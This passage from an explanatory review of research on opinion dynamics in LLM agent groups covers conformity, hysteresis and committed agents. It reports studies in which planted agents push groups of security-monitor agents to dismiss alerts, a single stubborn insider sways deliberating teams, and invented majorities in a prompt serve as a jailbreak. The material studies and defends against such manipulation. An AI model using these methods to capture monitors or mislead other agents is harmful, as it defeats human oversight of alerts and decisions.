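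De Marzo and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour. In one test, agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, some groups settled on each position, and when 45 did, virtually all groups stayed with biological sex classification. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification from every starting split. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups ended up on renewable energy from every starting split.

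### What "misaligned" means here

In the paper, a group is "collectively misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. The outcome need not be false, harmful or contrary to what people want. A group of tea-drinkers that settles on coffee counts as misaligned, and if Gemma's bias had pointed the other way, self-identification would have been the misaligned outcome. The press release goes further by warning of groups "collectively making the wrong decisions", but the experiment doesn't score any answer as right or wrong. The results show that a group's final position can depend on its history as well as on its members.

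How often this can happen depends on the model. More than 60% of the pairs are in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The two commercial models ran with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, so their shares may not hold with more reasoning. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B have fewer pairs in the region because their majority force is weaker.

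De Marzo and colleagues then checked the boundary against real groups. For each model, they drew 20 pairs at random and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the side that the bias opposes. Groups inside the region mostly stayed on that side and groups outside it returned to the side the bias favours, as the formula predicts. As in the naming game, one can forecast a group's behaviour from thorough tests on single agents, but here one also has to know where the group starts.

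The forecast also depends on the prompt. Five different introductions to the same list all produced the S-curve, but the values of β and h differed somewhat, enough to move a pair near the boundary across it. The effect of group size is less certain. In the experiment with letters, the majority force fell as groups grew, but in the follow-up, which covered three models and three pairs, it held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. If the follow-up result holds more widely, the critical group sizes may reflect models from 2023 and 2024 more than agents in general, and larger groups would be somewhat easier to trap.

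### Pushing a group and then letting go

A group inside the metastable region should stay where somebody pushes it. To test this, De Marzo and colleagues added committed agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. With 35 committed agents supporting biological sex classification, the Gemma group switched to that position and kept it after the committed agents left. In a choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewable energy after 225 committed agents left.

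Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The standard example is a piece of iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. The agents have no memory, but the past still affects them through the list of opinions they read. When the committed agents leave, each ordinary agent still reads the opinions of 49 others, most of whom switched during the push, so it stays with that majority.

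The experimenters also varied the pressure gradually, from 30 committed agents on one side to 30 on the other and back. The Gemma group flipped at a different point on the way out than on the way back, and between those points its side depended on where it had come from. The measured gap may overstate the effect, because the group had only 50 steps to settle at each new level of pressure. If a step means one agent's revision, as elsewhere in the paper, that is only one revision per agent. A group that is still catching up flips late in both directions, which widens the gap. But the measured tipping points track the theoretical ones closely across models and pairs, so the lag can't explain the whole effect.

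### Are the numbers small?

According to the paper's abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a group irreversibly. Thirty-five agents alongside 50 others make up 41% of the total, which few people would call small, but fewer can be enough. In the gradual test, the same group flipped with no more than 30, and De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases.

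Their theory shows when to expect which. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, so that 10 beside 50 is z = 0.2. Ordinary agents respond to the list as a whole, including the committed agents, and the lead on that list is

m_tot = (m + zs) / (1 + z),

where s is 1 if the committed agents push A and −1 if they push B. Using m_tot in the response curve and repeating the argument about the touching point gives the ratio at which the old majority collapses:

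z_c = β(1 − tanh²[β(m_tot + h)]) − 1.

The table applies this to 50 ordinary agents that have settled on one side. The last three columns give the smallest number of committed agents that would tip them to the other.

| Majority force β | Largest bias a contrary majority withstands (h_c) | Pushing against a bias of 0.1 | No bias | Pushing with a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
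| 2 | 0.27 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 22 | 17 | 12 |

A few committed agents are enough to shift a group if its majority force is weak, or if they push it towards what it already prefers. If the majority force is strong and they push against the group's bias, they have to make up between a quarter and a third of the group. In a real group of 50, chance may let a slightly smaller share succeed.

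This complicates two of the paper's warnings. De Marzo and colleagues expect the lowest tipping points deep inside the metastable region, which is right if "deep" means a bias close to zero. But a stronger majority force also takes a group deeper into the region, and it raises the number of committed agents needed. They also expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. Within model families, the larger model did tend to have the higher majority force, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. By their formula, groups of such models could be trapped on more topics, but trapping them would take more agents. Bringing them back would take fewer agents than pushing them did. At β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, for example, it takes 15 agents to move the group against its bias and 6 to bring it back.

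An attacker may not need that many agents, however, because an agent follows the majority in the list it reads. A minority that posts more often than everyone else, or that a recommendation algorithm favours, can look like a majority. Someone who controls the prompt could invent the other agents. De Marzo and colleagues describe this as a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to take a position it would otherwise refuse.

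Where agents never see a tally, committed agents have had much less success. In Dhayalkar's simulations, the committed tenth of agents could influence only one agent at a time. They cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 91.4% to 70.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 83.3% for Gemma-4B, but moved the average opinion by only about 0.03 for both models. Groups can also recover, as the security monitors in the next section show.

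### Groups with neighbours and arguments

One pair of numbers can describe a whole group here because every agent reads the same list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) generalises this to simulations of language-model societies. If all agents respond to one figure for the whole population, a single average agent can stand in for all N of them, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. The error does not vanish in large groups if each agent sees only its neighbours.

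De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put agents on a square grid where each saw only its four neighbours and chose between "yes" and "no". Bias outweighed conformity in all three small models. At the least random setting, a Llama 3.1 8B agent had a bias of 2.8 and a pull of 0.35 from each neighbour. If all four neighbours disagreed with it, their combined pull would be 1.4, half its bias, and by the fitted formula it would still give its preferred answer about 94% of the time. Groups like this agree because their members already prefer the same answer, so there is no opposing majority for them to get stuck in.

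The choice of words probably explains part of that result. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also found a strong preference for "yes" over "no", which is why they used letters. But Llama 3.1 8B is also the model whose groups never got stuck in the choice about sex and gender, so the two studies' results for this model are consistent.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents. Each agent had a persona, and each link between agents was friendly or unfriendly. Over eight rounds the agents sent one another short messages with their position and one reason for it. Some groups chose between two answers to a mathematics problem, and others agreed or disagreed with a political statement.

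The magnet comparison holds up well under these conditions. El and colleagues gave each agent its own bias and let friendly and unfriendly neighbours pull with different strengths. In the simplest version, the probability that agent i picks the first option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i,

where s_j is 1 or −1 depending on neighbour j's opinion, J_ij is 1 for a friendly link, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none, and g_i is the agent's bias. This is the same S-curve in different notation, with a sum over neighbours in place of the group's lead. After fitting separate strengths for the two kinds of link, El and colleagues predicted the next opinion on new questions with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The fit also worked in a mixed group of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In every model and type of question the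 fitted groups were on the ordered side of the transition, where weak opinions harden into strong ones, much as they do when De Marzo's β is above 1.

Predictions from the group's average alone did worse, at 54% to 74%, as expected when some links are unfriendly. This means β and h from a full list will not transfer directly to a team whose members talk to selected colleagues.

El and colleagues also found that initial majorities sometimes weakened or reversed, in as many as 11% to 12% of groups for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5 9B. On the mathematics problems, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. De Marzo's agents could not have favoured correct answers in this way, because they saw only a list of positions without reasons. Reasons may matter a good deal. Dhayalkar's agents exchanged only probabilities,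 and for four of the eight models, groups came to agree confidently on false claims.

Discussion still moved opinions in a consistent direction when there was no correct answer. For three of the four models, groups drifted to the right on the political statements, which El and colleagues attribute to biases in the underlying models. When the same agents discussed the same question over the same links four times, the runs often ended differently, so the model predicts the mix of outcomes better than the outcome of a single run.

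*Physics of Agents* does not test for hysteresis. Its groups had no committed agents to add and remove, and El and colleagues list controlled changes to opinions, messages and links as future work. It is therefore still unknown whether agents that exchange reasons would also stay where a temporary majority had pushed them.

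## Forecasting how a group of security monitors responds to manipulation

A security monitor looks at an alert and decides whether a person needs to see it. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, gave this job to groups of twelve Llama 3.1 8B agents and planted some that always dismissed the alert. They asked whether logs of a group's work before any attack are enough to forecast how far an attack will shift the group's decisions.

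Every agent in a run sees the same alert about data leaving the company shortly after a permissions change. It must either escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it as harmless. Each round consists of twelve random pairings, so an agent makes two decisions per round on average, without seeing its partner's current choice. Under the scoring in the prompt, an agent gains points for matching its partner and loses points for differing, in the same amounts as in the naming game with ten letters. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The agents are thus instructed to conform, and the experiment tests only which of the two actions they settle on.

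For the first 15 rounds, all twelve agents are honest. Then the experimenters replace k of them with agents committed to dismissing the alert. In the main tests, these agents are titled senior analysts and always give the same expert-sounding reason, while the honest agents' reasons stay hidden.

### Two alerts that look alike to a single agent

The six alerts range from one with incomplete logs and no innocent explanation to a documented false alarm. A lone agent dismisses the first with probability 0.01 and the last with probability 0.89. In two of the middle alerts, the data went to an approved backup company and the transfer matches the usual weekly job. These two differ in a minor log record, which is missing from one alert but arrived late in the other and matches the rest of the logs.

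A lone agent had a 0.388 probability of dismissing the missing-record alert and a 0.345 probability of dismissing the complete-record alert. It was therefore slightly more likely, by 0.043, to dismiss the missing-record alert, even though a complete record is the better reason to dismiss. Groups of honest agents reversed this order and widened the gap to 0.28, dismissing the missing-record alert about 26% of the time and the complete-record alert about 54% of the time.

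The comparison is slightly unfair because the lone agent's figures average two versions of the prompt, one listing escalation first and one listing dismissal first, while the groups saw only the version with escalation first. In that version, the lone agent's gap is 0.085 and is still in the opposite direction to the group's, so the averaging does not explain the reversal.

Neither alert has a correct answer, so a group that dismisses them more often has not broken any rule. To test a case with a correct answer, Magistrali and Shani added a written policy that forbids dismissing an alert when a required record is missing. In groups without committed agents, such an alert was dismissed 1.1% of the time. When six of the twelve agents were committed, the honest agents' rate was still 1.1% if the committed agents only acted, but rose to 4.9% if they also argued.

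### From ordinary logs to a forecast

The forecast starts with the response function g(d), the average probability that an honest agent dismisses the alert when d of the five partners it remembers did so. Magistrali and Shani read it off the logs of the honest rounds, once the agents' memories were full. For the missing-record alert it looks like this:

| Dismissals remembered (d) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
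|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dismissing, g(d) | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.266 | 0.347 | 0.490 | 0.661 |

The next step is to work out how often an agent will meet a dismissal during an attack. If the honest agents dismiss at a rate m and k of the N agents always dismiss, the chance is

φ = [(N − k)m + k] / N.

With three committed agents among twelve and an honest rate of 0.245, φ is (9 × 0.245 + 3) / 12 = 0.43.

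An agent's memory then holds a random number of dismissals. The forecast treats the five remembered partners as independent, like five tosses of a coin that lands on "dismiss" with probability φ, which gives the binomial distribution. Averaging the response function over it gives the honest agents' new rate,

F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5,

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to arrange d dismissals among five memories. In the example, F is 0.30.

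The estimate of 0.30 is too low, because honest agents who dismiss at that rate also show one another more dismissals. Putting 0.30 back into the formula gives 0.32, then 0.326, and the sequence settles at about 0.33. This is m*, the rate that satisfies m* = F(m*). Without committed agents, the same calculation gives 0.245, so three committed agents should raise the honest rate by about 0.08. Roughly 0.06 of that comes from their direct pressure, and the rest comes from honest agents responding to one another.

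### How close the forecasts came

The main test used the complete-record alert and three different numbers of committed agents. Magistrali and Shani recorded the forecasts before running the attacks in this test, although earlier attacks with one, three and six committed agents had helped them choose the type of model.

| Committed agents among twelve | Forecast dismissal rate | Outcome | Error |
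|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.005 |

The preset tolerance of 0.05 was too generous to prove much, because a constant guess of 0.65 would also have passed. The average error is more informative. The forecast, which was calibrated without any attack data, had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.018 for interpolating between the results of the earlier attacks and 0.029 for the constant guess.

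Some of this precision was luck, because two errors partly cancelled. At a given number of remembered dismissals, honest agents under attack dismissed more often than estimated from the logs, but they also remembered fewer dismissals than the binomial formula predicted. With two committed agents, these errors were +0.028 and −0.020, respectively.

The response function measured in groups of twelve also predicted outcomes in larger groups, though less accurately. With half the agents committed, the forecast for 24 agents was 0.710 and the outcome was 0.681. For 48 agents, the forecast was 0.707 and the outcome was 0.674. All ten forecasts in this series, which also included new groups of twelve, were too high, by at most 0.033. Group size was not the main cause, because the outcome for groups of twelve with four committed agents had also fallen, from 0.658 in the first test to 0.633. The experimenters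 had moved the model to different hardware and software since the first test. Recalibrating on logs from the new system removed about a quarter of the error under attack.

Forecasts extend more easily to larger groups here because each agent remembers five partners whatever the size of the group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) varied the number of accounts that agents followed. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of those accounts had shared it. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Forecasts that used only the fraction of accounts that had shared a post were wrong about how far it spread. Adding the number of accounts made the forecasts accurate, including about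 the tipping points.

### Where single-agent tests and logs fall short

Magistrali and Shani also tried forecasting without a group, by showing invented histories to a lone agent and recording its answers. This worked well for the alert with the written policy, but it overestimated the honest groups' dismissal rate by 0.18 for the complete-record alert. Logs have the advantage of containing the histories that agents actually produce, in the proportions in which they occur.

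Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, encountered a related problem with the same model. Fukushima used 31,824 queries to single agents to calculate that groups of 32 could no longer get stuck on the wrong verdict about a climate claim once agents read fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages on average. In 1,414 runs, however, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting split, even when three quarters of the agents started on that side.

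The queries had measured the influence of each message correctly, but the error was in the agents' prior, which depended on how a claim was worded. The agents tended to affirm whatever a claim asserted, so when Fukushima rewrote false claims as their negations, the groups affirmed those too and ended up right. When the prior was measured separately for each claim, the same theory reproduced the outcomes. For a second model, Qwen3 8B, it correctly predicted in 15 of 16 conditions whether a group had one resting point or two. Tests on single agents can therefore forecast a group's behaviour, but only if they use the exact question and prompt the group will face.

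Forecasts based on logs are least reliable where an attack would change the group's behaviour most, because logs cover only what has already happened. Honest groups rarely dismissed the missing-record alert, so the logs contained just 11 decisions by agents who remembered five dismissals, but an attack makes such memories common. When six committed agents had pressed for dismissal for thirty rounds, the forecast rate was 0.478 and the actual rate was 0.596, an error of more than twice the tolerance.

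Counting dismissals also leaves out what the attackers say. The worked example above predicts that three committed agents raise the dismissal rate for the missing-record alert by 0.08. In the experiment, committed agents that gave no reason raised it by 0.07, while those that gave their stock reason raised it by 0.21. Both kinds had the senior title, so the title does not explain the difference.

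Forecasting also requires a model whose response to the same alert varies. For nearly every alert, Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B either almost always dismissed it or almost never did, which left no variation to calibrate on. All the group results therefore come from one small model and one kind of task. They also come from groups in which any two agents can meet, but Passaro and colleagues found that the effect of committed agents depends heavily on their position in a network.

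### Capture and recovery

Magistrali and Shani call a group captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents have dismissed the alert in their latest decision, for three rounds in a row. With six committed agents, seven of eight groups reached this point within 20 rounds and the eighth within 60.

Ordinary fluctuation is enough to produce capture, without any switch to a new state. The honest agents in these groups dismissed the alert about 70% of the time. If six agents do so independently, at least five of them dismiss it in 42% of rounds, and a run of three such rounds will occur before long. Some groups without any committed agents also met the criterion, one of eight in one series and three of eight in another.

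To test recovery, the experimenters replaced the six committed agents with new honest ones after either 5 or 30 rounds of pressure. After another 30 rounds, the average dismissal rate was 0.529 for the short attack and 0.531 for the long one, compared with 0.529 and 0.543 before the attacks. Individual groups varied more, and for each attack length only five of eight ended within 0.05 of their starting rate.

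The agents' short memory helps explain why the longer attack did no more lasting damage than the shorter one. An agent keeps five interactions in memory and has about two per round, so its memory turns over in about three rounds. After that, continued pressure replaces old dismissals with new ones, and its effect cannot build up. Agents that write lasting notes might recover more slowly, or not at all, but the experiment did not test such agents.

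In another test, the experimenters waited for capture, then replaced the committed agents in four groups, made them honest in four others, and removed them from the remaining four. All twelve groups left the captured state within nine rounds. The four groups with agents removed, now down to six members each, re-entered it between rounds 48 and 56, but none was still captured at the end, and their average dismissal rate was back at 0.535. A small group can cross the capture threshold by chance, but four independent crossings would rarely all fall within the same nine rounds. The experimenters followed the other groups for only 55 or 60 rounds, so it is too early to conclude that removal is the worst remedy.

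### One resting point or two

De Marzo and colleagues found groups that stayed tipped after the committed agents had left. Whether a group returns to its resting point depends on how steep its response is. Suppose an attack ends with the dismissal rate 0.10 above that point. Each pass through F multiplies the excess by roughly the slope of F. At a slope of 0.5, the excess shrinks to 0.05, then to 0.025, and the group returns. At a slope above 1, the excess grows until the group reaches another resting point.

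The slope of F cannot exceed five times the largest step between neighbouring values of g(d), because an agent remembers five interactions. For the missing-record alert, the largest step in the table is 0.661 − 0.490 = 0.171, so the limit is about 0.86. For the complete-record alert, the limit is 0.904. Both limits are below 1, so F has only one resting point for each alert. Committed agents move that point upwards, and it moves back when they leave. In the metastable groups of the previous section, the slope exceeds 1 in the middle of the curve, which allows a second stable resting point.

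The 95% uncertainty interval for the limit of 0.904 runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so a slope slightly above 1 cannot be ruled out. But the limit is a worst case. The estimated slope at the resting point is 0.47, and when Magistrali and Shani resampled their logs, the slope stayed below 1 across the range of rates that the fitted curve can produce. This supports a single resting point for the fitted curve, but real agents have correlated memories and could behave differently.

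Temperature may also matter. It controls how random a model's choices are, and at lower values the model picks its preferred option more often. The monitors ran at 0.7. Converting their logged probabilities to 0.2, the value De Marzo and colleagues used, raises the limit to 1.19. A limit above 1 makes a second resting point possible but does not guarantee one, and nobody ran the monitors at 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature hardly changed the response curves of two larger models.

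The choice of model is a more likely explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B had a weak majority force in their experiments too. But Llama groups don't always have a single resting point. Fukushima's corrected calculation gives them two resting points for one of the four climate claims in the failed test. A group's behaviour after an attack therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

### Showing one another their reasons

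Letting honest agents read one another's reasons seems an obvious defence against attackers who argue. Magistrali and Shani first tried it on the missing-record alert with three committed agents. The attack raised the dismissal rate by 0.211 when the honest agents' reasons were hidden, but the rate fell by 0.021 when they were visible. Visibility gave the better result in all eight pairs of runs.

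Much of this protection came from a worse starting point. Before the attack, visible reasons had already raised the dismissal rate from 0.255 to 0.429. During the attack, the rate was 0.467 with hidden reasons and 0.408 with visible ones, a difference of only 0.06.

A stricter test on the complete-record alert separated the two effects. After 15 honest rounds, the experimenters copied each group's state and continued it twice, once with six committed agents and once without. They did this under three conditions, with the honest agents' reasons hidden, visible, or replaced by random words of the same length. In the last column, groups that were never captured are recorded as 60 rounds.

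| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissals without attackers | Dismissals with attackers | Increase (points) | Captured under attack | Average rounds to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Visible | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

Visible reasons again weakened the attackers' effect, to a fifth of its size with hidden reasons. Yet the groups reached capture 39 rounds earlier than with random words, the opposite of what Magistrali and Shani had predicted. They started closer to the threshold, and five of the six reached capture even without attackers.

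The figure of 39 rounds is too high an estimate of the harm, because random words themselves made agents much less willing to dismiss the alert. Visible reasons brought capture forward by only about three rounds compared with hidden ones. In an earlier comparison of eight groups, capture came later with visible reasons (a median of 31 rounds) than with hidden ones (12 rounds). It is therefore unsettled whether visible reasons speed up or delay capture.

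Some of the reasons were also poor evidence of why an agent chose its action. The experimenters drew each agent's action at random from its measured probabilities, so the action sometimes contradicted the reason written alongside it. In the runs with visible reasons, excluding the matched runs, 11% of honest decisions had a reason the model wrote afterwards to fit the action, and 16% had none.

Peers' reasoning can mislead honest agents even when nobody is attacking. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified 487 cases in which a GPT-4o agent adopted a peer's answer after reading its peers' reasoning, but had kept its own answer when asked to reconsider and when shown only their answers. The agent went from wrong to right in 30% of these cases, from right to wrong in 34%, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest.

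Making agents harder to persuade can also make them harder to correct. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models and found that prompts which helped a model keep a correct answer when its peers were wrong also made it slower to accept a correction when they were right. The exception was asking the model to work through the question before answering, which improved both abilities on questions whose answers the model could derive itself.

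Magistrali and Shani tried a compromise in two pilot groups, giving equal weight to an agent's private judgement and to its judgement after seeing its peers. Neither group reached capture, but the attackers' effect shrank by only 1.6 points, short of the three-point minimum set in advance. Agents that completely ignored their peers also avoided capture.

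## A single insider in a group that deliberates

The security monitors, up to half of which were attackers, compared verdicts in random pairs. Many teams of agents are smaller and talk more, with four or six agents answering a question separately, then reading one another's reasons and revising their answers over several rounds. An insider is a manipulator that joins such a team as an ordinary member. It can only argue and refuse to change its answer, because it cannot rewrite the others' instructions or block their messages.

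In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a single insider can sway a group. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990 to describe how people revise their opinions in discussions.

### Three pulls on every opinion

In DeGroot's averaging, an agent's starting opinion has no further hold on it once it has moved. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the starting opinion keeps pulling the agent back. Abedini and colleagues write the rule as

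b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t),

where b_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, for instance the probability it gives to answer B. The three terms are:

- the pull of the initial belief s_i, which the agent held before it heard from anyone, with a strength γ_i called stubbornness;
- the retention of the current opinion, governed by α_i;
- the pull of the peers, where w_ij is the share of its attention that agent i gives to agent j.

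Suppose γ is 1/4 and α is 2/3. The initial belief then has a weight of 1/4, the current opinion 1/2 and the peers' average 1/4. If an agent started at 0.8, is now at 0.6 and reads peers' opinions that average 0.2, it moves to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the peers stay at 0.2, the agent's opinion converges to 0.5, halfway between its initial belief and the peers' average.

It stops halfway because an opinion at rest no longer changes, so the retention term merely reproduces it, and the balance between the other two terms decides where it lies. The peers' part in that balance is

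ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α],

and the initial belief has the rest, 1 − ψ. In the example, ψ is 0.5. I will call it the peer pull. Greater stubbornness lowers it, and so does greater retention, as long as the agent has some stubbornness to begin with. Other versions of the model, such as the one in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), have no separate retention term and include the agent's own current opinion among the ones it averages.

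### Why one immovable agent takes over

If all the honest agents are fully agreeable (γ = 0), the model reduces to DeGroot's averaging, in which a single committed agent eventually brings everyone to its opinion. Retention slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

This holds in any connected network. Once opinions stop changing, each honest agent's opinion equals the weighted average of its peers' opinions. The honest agent whose opinion is furthest from the insider's has no peer further away than itself, so its peers must all be exactly as far away. The same applies to their peers, and so on along the links. If these links eventually reach the insider, whose distance from itself is zero, then the largest distance is zero and every honest agent shares the insider's opinion.

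The result does not depend on the insider being competent or well regarded. If other agents give it little attention, the takeover is slower but still happens. For example, if a hub agent with a retention of 0.5 gives the insider a fifth of its attention, the insider's direct influence closes only a tenth of the gap between them per round, and the agents beyond the hub follow later.

### What a place in the network is worth

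If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the group no longer converges on one opinion. Each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's initial beliefs, and the insider's share r is the weight of its own initial belief in the group's average final opinion. If r is 0.3 and the insider had argued for a number 10 points higher, the group's average would have ended 3 points higher.

Abedini and colleagues compare two layouts. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent's messages. In a star, one agent is the hub and the others exchange messages only with it, much as helpers do with an orchestrating agent. For N agents, including the insider, their formulas can be written as follows.

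At the hub of a star:

r = [1 + (N − 1)ψ] / N.

In a fully connected group:

r = [1 + (N − 1)x] / N, with x = ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)].

At the edge of a star:

r = [1 + y + (N − 2)ψy] / N, with y = ψw / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)].

Here w is the attention an honest agent gives the insider. The 1 in each bracket is the insider's own opinion, which counts towards the average.

When the insider is the hub, the other agents hear from nobody else, so each takes a share ψ of its opinion from the insider, regardless of w. In a fully connected group, an honest agent takes a share x from the insider, both by reading it directly and by reading other honest agents who have already absorbed some of its opinion. Hence x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], which gives the formula above. When the insider is at the edge, it reaches only the hub, which absorbs a share y and passes on a smaller share, ψy, to the rest.

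The example has six agents with a peer pull of 0.5 and equal attention, so w = 0.2. The table also gives the share an honest agent would have in the insider's place, which comes from solving the same equations for a group without an insider.

| Position | Insider's share | Honest agent's share in the same place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Fully connected group | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
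| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Two thirds of the hub insider's influence therefore comes from its position, so an honest agent at the hub would have it too. The gap between hub and edge shrinks from 0.35 to 0.08 when manipulation is measured against the same group with an ordinary agent in the manipulator's place.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that stars have a lower safety margin than fully connected groups, which is true if the attacker can choose the hub. An insider placed at random in this star is most likely at the edge, so its average share is 0.29, slightly less than the 0.31 it would have in the fully connected group.

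### Larger groups and the insider's share of attention

Adding honest agents reduces an insider's influence only if the other agents pay less attention to the insider. The table compares the group of six with a group of 101, both with a peer pull of 0.5.

| Position | 6 agents | 101 agents, equal attention | 101 agents, insider keeps 0.2 of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
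| Fully connected group | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

As the group grows without limit, the hub's share approaches ψ in either case. With equal attention, the other two shares approach zero. With fixed attention, they approach ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)] and ψ²w / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)], or 0.17 and 0.06 in this example. In the fully connected group of 101, an insider who keeps a fifth of everyone's attention has roughly nine times the share it would have with equal attention, though it still loses some of its influence.

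In the fully connected group of six, the insider would need over two thirds of everyone's attention to have more than half the say. An insider at the edge of the star could not get more than half even with the hub's entire attention. An insider at the hub has more than half whenever the peer pull exceeds 0.4.

### How well the model fits real groups

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four to eight agents, in which one agent was an insider that defended a wrong answer. The agents ran on six models and answered 200 multiple-choice questions, half about everyday knowledge and half about choosing a software tool. In each of ten rounds, every agent gave a probability for each option. The agents were not given the equation, so the researchers fitted its parameters to these probabilities afterwards.

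The fitted curves accounted for 85% of the variation in the agents' opinions with Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, and for up to 98% with Gemini 3 Flash. The typical error was between 4 and 14 percentage points. When Abedini and colleagues fitted the curves only to the rounds up to the seventh and forecast the last three, the curves accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

That is a good fit for such a simple rule, but the test is easier than it sounds. Most groups settle within ten rounds, so a guess that nothing changes after round 7 might also have done well. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the parameters varied between questions in groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents, so values fitted to one question don't carry over to the next. An agent's influence depended most on how confident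 it was compared with the others. This helps a group whose confident members tend to be right, but an insider can sound certain about everything.

The ranking of positions was more consistent than any single parameter. The researchers took questions that the honest agents got right without an insider, and counted how often an honest agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the insider at the hub, 33% in fully connected groups and 24% with the insider at the edge. The order was the same across the model families, although some were much easier to mislead than others. Going from four agents to eight generally reduced the insider's success, but the reduction was smallest when the insider was at the hub.

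Plain averaging had done badly in an earlier test. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) assigned 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents opinions for, neutral on or against topics such as bitcoin and veganism, and let them talk for 80 rounds. The groups usually came to agree, but DeGroot's averaging model missed their final opinions by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicted the correct category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, whereas groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, opinions drifted towards support instead.

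The theory did predict how fast the agents agreed. If λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the influence-weight matrix with the second-largest absolute value, disagreement should halve every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, or about 6.6 rounds for λ₂ = 0.9. The measured times were close to this prediction. The opinion the agents settled on depended more on the model's leaning than on the network.

Stubbornness alone cannot repair that error. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, every final opinion is still a weighted average of the initial ones, so a group that starts almost entirely in favour of bitcoin ends up in favour of it. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, therefore added a fourth pull, towards an opinion that depends on the model and the topic but not on where the agents started:

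z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b.

Here z lists the agents' opinions, W is the table of influence weights, b is the model's own leaning, and the three λ's add up to 1. In networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents that argued about contested topics, including this leaning reduced the accumulated error in the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

Abedini and colleagues probably did not need the extra term because their honest agents started from their own answers, so the initial belief and the model's leaning were the same. Yazici and colleagues assigned opinions that the model did not necessarily share, and the agents drifted back towards the model's leaning. That leaning helps or hinders an insider in such a group, depending on which side the insider argues for. Even four pulls may not fully explain how agents change their opinions, since Dhayalkar's small models sometimes moved away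 from the peer they had just read.

### The price of stubbornness

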